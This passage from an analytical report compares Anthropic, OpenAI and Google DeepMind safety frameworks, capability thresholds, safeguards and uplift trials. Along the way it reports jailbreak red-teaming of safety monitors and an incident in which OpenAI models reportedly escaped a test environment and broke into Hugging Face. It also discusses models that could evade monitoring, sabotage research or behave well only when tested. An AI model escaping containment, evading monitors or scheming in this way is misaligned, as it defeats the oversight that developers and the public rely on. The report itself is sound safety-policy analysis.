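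Opinion on the safeguard standards was more divided. Stein-Perlman at first found the new security standard too vague because it omitted many of the old one's specific measures, such as keeping the weights in central, restricted storage. Another commenter replied that the new standard was clearer about what mattered most, because it named the attackers Anthropic must defend against and described how the company should check its defences. Stein-Perlman came to agree, and wrote that tying a company to particular measures would waste resources when nobody knew which would work best. Stein-Perlman added, however, that such general commitments are strong only if outsiders audit them.

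Version 2.0 calls for an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. An Anthropic employee argued in the discussion that no third party could yet do a fuller audit. Someone from METR replied that METR had limited capacity and could not promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading company, but that the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

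## OpenAI's April 2025 revision: capability thresholds with their own safeguard requirements

OpenAI rewrote its framework on 15 April 2025, six months after Anthropic's revision, and separated capability thresholds from safeguard requirements in much the same way. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the old scores for risk before and after safeguards with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and lists the safeguards each one requires. Safeguards do not affect whether a model counts as having crossed a threshold.

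OpenAI used to repeat the capability tests with safeguards switched on. In the changelog, it calls this a "flawed approach", and it now plans to assess each safeguard separately. It adds that reducing risk does not usually require reducing capability, so restricting a model to trusted users can now count as a safeguard in its own right.

### High and Critical

A model reaches High if its abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if they create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because it hadn't used them in carrying out the framework. That reason seems fair, since the old rules allowed it to release a model with either score.

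The thresholds apply to three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A category qualifies only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological weapons became one of five Research Categories, which OpenAI is still studying and which lack High or Critical thresholds. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that have already been identified.

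| Threshold | What the model can do | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical: High | Help people with basic training create known threats | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity: High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
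| AI self-improvement: High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Any field: Critical | Varies by field | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a standard | Same | Same |

All three High thresholds require the same security controls, but the other safeguards depend on whether users or the model itself might cause the harm. In biology, OpenAI mainly worries about users, but in cybersecurity it also worries about the model, because a model skilled at hacking might escape its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) or evade the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. The High threshold for self-improvement requires only security controls because OpenAI treats it as a milestone by which the company should have made significant progress on the safety research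 and security it will need at the Critical threshold.

Anthropic required a case about misaligned goals at its threshold for automated AI research, while OpenAI required misalignment safeguards at its threshold for hacking. A model could undermine its developer by breaking out of containment or sabotaging the developer's research, so there is a good argument for requiring such safeguards at both thresholds.

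Two of the High definitions are also less precise than they look. Stein-Perlman points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the biology definition doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to create a biological threat or all of them. The cybersecurity definition depends on automation, but a model could make human hackers far more dangerous before it automated their work. OpenAI does use a fixed baseline for biology, comparing the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

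### Halting at Critical

The Critical thresholds are much higher. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to equipment. In cybersecurity, the model must find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and execute new attack strategies when given only a general goal. For self-improvement, one test is whether the model speeds up progress fivefold for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration was roughly a doubling, though it applied to progress across the whole field.

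For all three, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would allow development to resume once OpenAI had specified the safeguards, even if it had not implemented them. Another part of the framework prevents this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Lowering such a model's score with safeguards is no longer enough to let OpenAI continue developing it, which partly answers Mowshowitz's objection to the 2023 rule.

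In April 2025, however, OpenAI had not specified a Critical standard in any field. It had no models at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. With the halt, OpenAI was promising to work out the hardest requirements later, as Anthropic had with its undefined ASL-4. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in September 2026, for cybersecurity, and announced the rating in *Path to Astra*.

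The halt also depends on OpenAI recognising that a model has reached the Critical threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several experts thought the incident met the definition of Critical. One of them, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought so on a plain reading but saw room for dispute. The definition calls for exploits "of all severity levels", and the ones used in the break-in may not have included the most severe kinds. A model can also meet the definition by executing a new attack strategy, though people can dispute what counts as new.

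### A dispute over High cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that this coding model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Anthropic's policy has a similar default for models that may have reached a threshold.

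The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that the framework required. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies.

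The framework gives some support to both sides. Its list of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy, but the accompanying risk description does, in the sentence about models that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because a reader would look for the requirements in that list.

OpenAI also had a simpler answer available. The framework gives five claims that it could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate:

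- the model cannot carry out the harm autonomously
- it reliably applies human values, even in unfamiliar situations
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm
- people and other AI systems watch its actions and can stop it
- it lacks the access or permissions it would need to cause the harm

OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that the first claim satisfied it, but it would still have needed good evidence. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it outperformed human experts at sabotaging AI models in a simple simulated setting. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on inability.

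The first claim is odd in a list of safeguards because it describes something the model can't do. OpenAI acknowledges this in its table of examples, which lists possible safeguards for this claim as "not applicable". The framework therefore doesn't fully separate capabilities from safeguards here, and a mistake in measuring autonomy could leave a model that has the capability but no safeguard against it.

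By the time of the Hugging Face break-in, the autonomy condition looked much easier to meet, since the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

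### Measuring what a model can do

OpenAI ties testing to deployments rather than to increases in computing power. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks at that threshold. This includes major internal systems that act on their own, and changes such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model.

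The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they run it with its most capable settings and the best available scaffolding. When OpenAI checked GPT-5.3-Codex against the thresholds, it counted any remaining refusals as successes, so a refusal could only make the model look more dangerous.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. It bases its final judgement on all the evidence, so a model that reaches the preset scores does not automatically count as High.

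Version 2 is weaker than the 2023 framework on fine-tuning. The earlier framework promised tests on models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, but version 2 mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release the weights. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall to see an update. The omission matters most for security, because tests without fine-tuning may underestimate what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

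Stein-Perlman noticed a related gap in the framework, which doesn't include a safety buffer to allow for better elicitation. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model might do, since elicitation will improve, but a developer needs an upper bound to decide whether a model is safe, and a buffer would provide one.

### A separate test for each safeguard

OpenAI first lists the plausible ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, then picks safeguards for each and decides how to measure them and what result it needs. For harm by malicious users, it can rely on three kinds of claim, separately or together.

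| Claim | What OpenAI must show | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help, even with jailbreaks | Red-teaming that records how much effort each success took; public rewards for finding jailbreaks |
| Usage monitoring | OpenAI can stop or catch misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Share of harmful requests detected; time taken to fix a new jailbreak; number of accounts testers can open unnoticed |
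| Trust-based access | The people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm | Gradual release to larger groups, with monitoring for abuse |

A robustness test would distinguish the version of the hypothetical model Larch with fragile refusals from the version with sturdy ones. The old method scored them the same. Trust-based access has the weakest test of the three, because a gradual release reveals misplaced trust only after someone has abused it.

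GPT-5.3-Codex is an example of how the claims work together. Its system card summarises an internal safeguards report whose details OpenAI kept private, partly because they might help attackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and passes it to a slower model, which assesses how dangerous it is. Logged-in users have access to the advanced capabilities by default, but those who frequently use the riskier ones must verify their identity.

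On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 88.8% of the dangerous responses. The chance of catching an attacker could be higher, because a major cyberattack requires many steps and OpenAI tracks the behaviour of accounts over time. If an attacker needed five dangerous responses and the monitor independently missed 11.2% of them, the chance of it missing all five would be 0.112⁵, or less than one in 50,000. But a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again, so the misses can't be treated as independent.

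The red-teaming results suggest this is a real problem. In 1,375 hours, testers working with earlier models found six universal jailbreaks, which got past the monitor on all six sample requests, and 14 partial ones. In a separate exercise, they found 132 cases in which the monitor failed to block something it should have. The UK government's AI Security Institute took only about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when allowed up to 200 tries at each.

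OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks its red-teamers had found did not need to delay the release, because of their nature and because it had other layers of protection. This may have been right, since someone who makes 200 attempts at the same request gives OpenAI a good chance to notice and close the account. But the card does not give a number of jailbreaks, or of hours needed to find one, that would have changed the decision.

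### Two reports and one final decision

OpenAI collects its test results in a Capabilities Report, formerly called the scorecard, and adds a Safeguards Report. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the two reports parallel Anthropic's. The Safeguards Report lists the measures against each route to severe harm, with evidence of how well those measures work, an estimate of the remaining risk and any important limitations.

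The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, weighs four things:

- how capable the model is
- what severe harm that capability could cause
- which safeguards are in place and how well they work
- how much risk already comes from other companies' models

The group can ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend deployment, stronger safeguards or a more limited release. It still has to judge the residual risk, as it did when it gave a post-mitigation score, but it can now trace that judgement to evidence about particular safeguards. If a jailbreak defeats one of them, OpenAI can revise the Safeguards Report without changing its assessment of the model's capabilities. Unlike the others, the fourth input can change because of a rival's actions, and OpenAI reserves the right, under certain conditions, to adjust its safeguards in response.

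The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review such decisions, and the board may reverse them.

### How much the framework guarantees

Stein-Perlman thought version 2 was clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and that its routes to preventing misuse were valid, whereas the old version had been deeply confused about them. His main complaint was that the High standard is "super vague". It requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That would be a sensible requirement for any dangerous capability, and outsiders learn very little from it about what High protection is.

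The criticism applies more strongly to misalignment. OpenAI can satisfy the misalignment standard with one or more of the five claims, and the suggested evidence includes how models behaved in tests or past deployments. Stein-Perlman argued that a scheming model could behave well in tests and take catastrophic actions only rarely after release, so good behaviour would not be strong evidence.

Security has a similar problem, because OpenAI does not name the attackers that its High controls should stop. The controls include sound practices such as strong authentication, limited access and regular outside audits. But Google DeepMind at least gives a RAND security level, and Anthropic lists the groups that its ASL-3 standard does and does not cover. Without such a target, auditors might confirm that OpenAI had followed every practice and still not know whether a criminal gang could steal the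 weights.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands of OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They found that it requests evaluation in only three of 24 categories of AI risk and never demands any mitigation. They also argue that dropping the label "medium" encourages OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities for severe harm.

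Some of this follows from their definitions. They use "demand" only for something nobody can work around, and they observe that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". Hardly any voluntary policy could meet that definition. Their argument about medium capabilities is also weak, because the 2023 framework already let OpenAI release such models. Their point about authority is much stronger. The chief executive can bypass the advisers or reject their recommendations, so neither report can stop a release unless the chief executive or the board agrees to stop it.

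Since they wrote, California's SB 53 has also made the wording of these frameworks more important. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI's framework specifies when misalignment safeguards are required. Proving that OpenAI had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would be much harder.

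There are good reasons to keep the standard flexible. OpenAI presents its example safeguards as illustrations rather than a checklist and notes that many of them need more research. A fixed list could also force the company to use measures against one danger that suit another. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wanted to stop attackers while leaving the same techniques available to people who test and repair software, so it relied partly on knowing who its users were.

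This is a strong case for letting OpenAI choose its safeguards, but the company could still publish how much protection they must provide. For example, it could commit to withholding a model if skilled testers find a universal jailbreak within a stated number of hours, without specifying how to prevent one. Under the framework, staff are already supposed to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so publishing some of those thresholds before a release would require no new kind of test.

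## Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5: applying the frameworks near a threshold

Between March and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released four models that were close to a capability threshold in the companies' own tests. None of the companies announced that a model had crossed a threshold, but for three of the four models they applied the kind of safeguards that crossing it would have required.

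| Model | Threshold in question | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | CBRN-3 | Undetermined; could not rule it out | Applied both ASL-3 standards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March onwards) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks | Not reached, but close enough for an alert | Tested more often and sped up work on safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | High, biological and chemical | No definitive evidence; treated as High | Applied High safeguards |
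| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Help with CBRN attacks | Alert reached; threshold undecided | Added safeguards, with a safety case |

### Claude Opus 4

According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the weapons threshold to stay under the ASL-2 standards, but it had improved on test tasks related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protection even if it had not yet found that the model needed it. It wanted the protections ready before they became compulsory, and it expected their first version to need a good deal of fixing.

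The most informative test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8–10 outside contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use one of the two models with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, though every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic therefore put the uplift at 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

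Anthropic estimated from its threat analysis that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times. But 2.8 times the control group's score is 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score, and both averages had a margin of ±13 points. Within those margins, the true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3 times (50 ÷ 38) to about 6.3 times (76 ÷ 12). Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, which seems right for such a small trial.

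The upper line makes less sense. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, pointed out that five times the control score of 25% is 125%, and that Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* records the same objection and a reply from Anthropic's side that the company measures uplift in several ways and knows this metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic also gave an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a score of 80%, it is 3.2 times the control score, and only ten points separate acceptable risk from significant extra risk.

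The other biological tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five tries | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, success within five tries | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |

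On the first virology task, Opus 4 exceeded the score set for ruling the threshold in. It scored slightly below Sonnet 3.7's 18 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered that test unreliable because people graded the answers. The image questions were no longer informative, since even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts on them. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

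The tests did not clearly show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold either. Both of its virology scores were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rules called for more evaluation, and its uplift trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its conclusion that Sonnet 4 could stay under ASL-2. That conclusion may well be correct, because Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4 in most of the evidence, but Anthropic reached it by judging the evidence as a whole.

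Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with both ASL-3 standards in force. Earlier that month, it had narrowed the security standard's coverage of insiders. The deployment safeguards largely followed the layers Anthropic had planned in October 2024. The real-time classifiers block only a narrow range of dangerous help, and Anthropic designed them mainly against universal jailbreaks, because someone developing a weapon would need many answers over a long period. Anthropic also offers rewards to outsiders who report jailbreaks. It lists more than 100 security controls. One of the less common ones limits how fast data can leave its systems, so copying the large model weight files would be slow and the company would have time to notice a theft.

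"ASL-3 protection" for Opus 4 was narrower than a reader of the threshold would expect. The threshold covers all CBRN weapons, but the new classifiers covered only biology at first, because Anthropic thought biology accounted for the vast majority of the risk. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* includes an exchange explaining that the strongest protections therefore did not cover attacks that outside testers had demonstrated, since those attacks concerned chemical weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

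### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July 2025, could browse websites, run code and do multi-step research. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Yet OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports capabilities close to those of o3, which the company had released in April without that classification.

ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, although all of them beat the average human expert's 40%. It scored higher than any other OpenAI model on a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. Eight members of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found it roughly equal to o3 except on tasks that required combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that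 required searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. A change to the product during testing lowered some of the agent's scores, so SecureBio may have underestimated it.

OpenAI asked seven biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent without refusal training. They thought it could significantly help graduate students and researchers from other fields. It still gave wrong details that could set back a fairly experienced person by months, and the specialists thought the greatest danger was a resourceful novice who persisted despite such errors.

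OpenAI concluded that it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as High. It explained that its earlier models had already been on the cusp, and that a series of small improvements could together carry a model across the threshold even if no single one looked important. This is a good reason to act without waiting for a dramatic result, but a weaker one for starting with this particular model, because the threshold might equally well have been crossed a model or two earlier. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, makes this criticism about o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. According to the post, OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful help.

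OpenAI's safeguards resembled Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers to questions about legitimate but risky research. A two-stage monitor checked conversations about biology, and OpenAI later used a similar one for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also banned accounts that sought dangerous material. During two days of red-teaming, its reviewers found and banned every active tester. According to the AI Lab Watch post, bans probably would not stop a determined attacker, who could open several accounts.

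OpenAI also ran an uplift trial, but used it to test these safeguards. Participants with scientific backgrounds outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes on producing biological agents, one with ordinary web search and one with a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the anthrax quiz, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. Each average is based on 33 to 48 people.

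OpenAI tested whether the agent had raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, which it counted as a large effect. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead whether the effect was smaller than that would give about 0.05 and 0.01, so the trial is fairly good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. It is also almost no evidence about whether the model had crossed the High threshold, because the participants used it with safeguards on. Anthropic removed the safeguards in its trial and gave people two days, so the two sets of results can't be compared, even though both companies measured "uplift". Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies from the same month, credits only Anthropic with a trial of this kind.

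Red-teamers found weaknesses in the safeguards. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to confidential information about the monitors, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. For the 16 submissions, it says it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the monitoring could become a single point of failure. It also thought the agent was more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

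Because OpenAI fixed what the testers found, the results don't show how hard it would be to find the next jailbreak. OpenAI acknowledged that other, undiscovered jailbreaks might exist, but argued that they would be hard to find and that it could respond before an attacker finished weeks or months of work.

Security is the least documented part of the decision. The card covers it in two short paragraphs, which mention access controls, limits on outgoing data and teams that look for insider threats. The AI Lab Watch post criticized OpenAI for never plainly stating that it had met its High security standard. It also noted that this was the first time OpenAI's argument for a release had depended on safeguards rather than on the model lacking dangerous capabilities. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the system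 as High without waiting for definitive evidence.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing its safety results. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a report a spokesperson had promised a week earlier, though the company said it had tested the model before release. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, Google promised the dangerous-capability results for later. Those results appeared that summer in the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and included a warning.

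Google sets an alert threshold below each Critical Capability Level (CCL) to identify models that may soon reach the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with high-impact cyberattacks. The CCL requires help that cuts an attacker's costs at least tenfold. As a proxy for this, Google used 48 hacking challenges, 12 of them meant for experienced professionals, and the model solved six of those 12. A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 to 50 attempts. Google judged that the model still performed too poorly on realistic problems to have reached the CCL. It responded to the alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on mitigations, and the extra tests found no model at the CCL.

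These scores are hard for outsiders to compare over time because Google later made some of the challenges more realistic, and therefore harder. The more capable Deep Think model solved only four of the 12. Google also sets the alert threshold at different levels in different fields. In AI research, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% of the best human ones without setting off an alert, because Google had set the threshold above human performance. It did so because it expected AI to catch up with people early on the short, self-contained tasks in the test.

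Deep Think, which works on several lines of reasoning in parallel, followed on 1 August. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with CBRN attacks, and that deciding whether it had reached the CCL would take further study. The finding rested mainly on estimates by eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through attack scenarios and judged how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They judged that it helped substantially more than web search in some parts of the process. To avoid helping attackers, Google didn't publish the estimates or the details of the scenarios.

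An alert is supposed to leave time to prepare, but Google reported this one at the same time as it said it could not rule out the CCL. Only that summer, *Gemini 2.5* had predicted that models developed before the next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach any CCL outside cybersecurity. Google detected the change because it tested Deep Think, which was exceptionally capable, outside the regular schedule, but the forecast had given little warning.

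By launch, Google had filters on dangerous answers, automated monitoring with human review, and measures against abusive accounts, and it had red-teamed the full set. It wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before release. The capability tests had used the model without these protections, so they measured its capabilities separately from the safeguards. Google did not need to upgrade its security for this CCL, because it already considered itself in line with RAND's level 2, the level its framework recommended.

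### Acting without a finding

The closer a model is to a capability threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A weak model fails the easy tests, which is enough to rule it out. A strong one passes them, and the developer then needs larger trials or laboratory studies, which may take months. In the meantime, it can hold the model back, release it with the old safeguards, or release it with stronger ones. Unnecessary safeguards would use some extra computing and leave some scientists' legitimate questions unanswered, but people could die if necessary ones were missing. A company may therefore prefer to release the model with stronger safeguards, which also lets it launch on time, even if it doesn't think the danger is likely.

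Separate thresholds and standards make it easy to apply safeguards as a precaution and to describe that decision. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, giving Opus 4 the ASL-3 measures would have meant calling it an ASL-3 model, which was a claim about its knowledge and abilities. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard would have required a pre-mitigation score of either medium or high for ChatGPT agent. In 2025 both companies could name the standard they were applying and leave the capability question open. They could also reverse the decision without claiming that the model had changed. Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it did not need ASL-3.

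Applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 was less voluntary than the word "precaution" can suggest. Anthropic describes the decision as proactive and points out that its policy lets it use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. But the policy also requires the higher standard when Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold. Although Anthropic chose to prepare early, it would have broken its policy by releasing Opus 4 under ASL-2 once the tests had failed to rule the threshold out.

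Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, similarly said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't certain the model posed severe bioweapons risks but hadn't ruled it out. Ho and Berg thought this largely justified, but were much less satisfied with the evidence because the public benchmarks were mostly saturated, the private tests were described in too little detail to interpret, and no company had tested whether people could do the physical laboratory work. They also noted that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous capabilities, since safeguards are a nuisance. Anthropic addresses some of these criticisms in its system card, explaining that it keeps some thresholds and results confidential but shares the full assessment with outside testing partners, and that it has funded longer studies of practical laboratory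 skills.

If a company applies safeguards before establishing that a model needs them, the public may never learn whether it did. Once the safeguards are running, the company has little reason to spend months finding out, because a positive result would not change how it protects the model and a negative one would mainly save it some inconvenience. In a later account, Anthropic still described Opus 4 as a model for which it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. The testers had moved on to the next threshold by the time of a later Anthropic system card, whose contents list includes an uplift trial and two rounds of red-teaming for ASL-4 but no repeat of the weapons-acquisition trial.

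OpenAI and Google have also taken precautions without establishing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology, again without definitive evidence. A year later, it was treating GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that this 2026 model got extra cyber tests because its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and Google kept mitigations active for both cyber and CBRN risks.

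A definite answer would still be useful to people outside the companies. If ChatGPT agent had crossed the High threshold by a wide margin, o3 had quite possibly crossed it too, and the public had been using o3 for three months without the High safeguards. Governments deciding how to treat models with freely downloadable weights, which no company can monitor, would also want to know whether a capability is dangerous. Better tests would help, but Ho and Berg doubt that even laboratory trials would settle the question. A simple task in a well-equipped laboratory may overstate how much a model helps, while a short trial with unmotivated volunteers may understate it.

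### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

By 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with AI R&D-4, its threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. The checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks can show that a model is below the threshold only if the model fails it. Once models pass, somebody has to judge whether a model could do the whole job, including the parts that no benchmark covers.

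In October 2025, Anthropic finished a pilot sabotage risk report on Opus 4, which examined the danger that the model might act on misaligned goals. Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 did not cross the research threshold, so the policy did not require the report. Anthropic prepared it as practice for later models, and METR reviewed it externally. The report on Opus 4.6 followed on 10 February 2026.

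In May 2025, Anthropic applied the full standard to Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold. In February 2026, although it found the research threshold increasingly hard to rule out, it decided that Opus 4.6 was below that threshold and published the sabotage report anyway. That decision depended heavily on the judgement of a company that wanted to release the model. Outsiders who distrusted that judgement could still read the sabotage report, whose argument did not depend entirely on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

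Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new policy. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of that model's system card, the new process puts less weight on determining whether a model has crossed specific thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must discuss how it affects the company's latest risk report.

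## Changing the required safeguards while the threshold stays the same

Once a company defines thresholds and safeguards separately, it can revise either one alone. If the hypothetical model Larch has crossed the biology threshold, its developer can later decide that such models need weaker classifiers or stronger security without claiming that Larch has changed. Between 2024 and 2026, the three companies tightened some safeguard requirements and loosened others, or reserved the right to do so.

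| Case | What happened to the safeguards | What happened to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor clauses of Anthropic (2024) and OpenAI (2025) | May become weaker if a rival is careless | Nothing |
| Anthropic's version 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind's version 3.1 (April 2026) | Security for misuse CCLs rises from level 2 to "2+" | Misuse CCLs unchanged; lower thresholds added |
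| Anthropic's version 3.0 (February 2026) | Many requirements become recommendations | Partly rewritten |
| OpenAI's first Critical model (August–September 2026) | Particular controls take the place of a halt | Nothing |

### If a rival is less careful

In a footnote in version 2.0 of its policy, kept in version 2.2, Anthropic says it might lower its Required Safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. The reason is that Anthropic's models would add only a little to the risk the rival had already created. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework lets OpenAI do much the same under different conditions.

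| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Developed or released a High or Critical model |
| Evidence needed | Not specified | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Effect on risk | Anthropic's own contribution would be small | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk |
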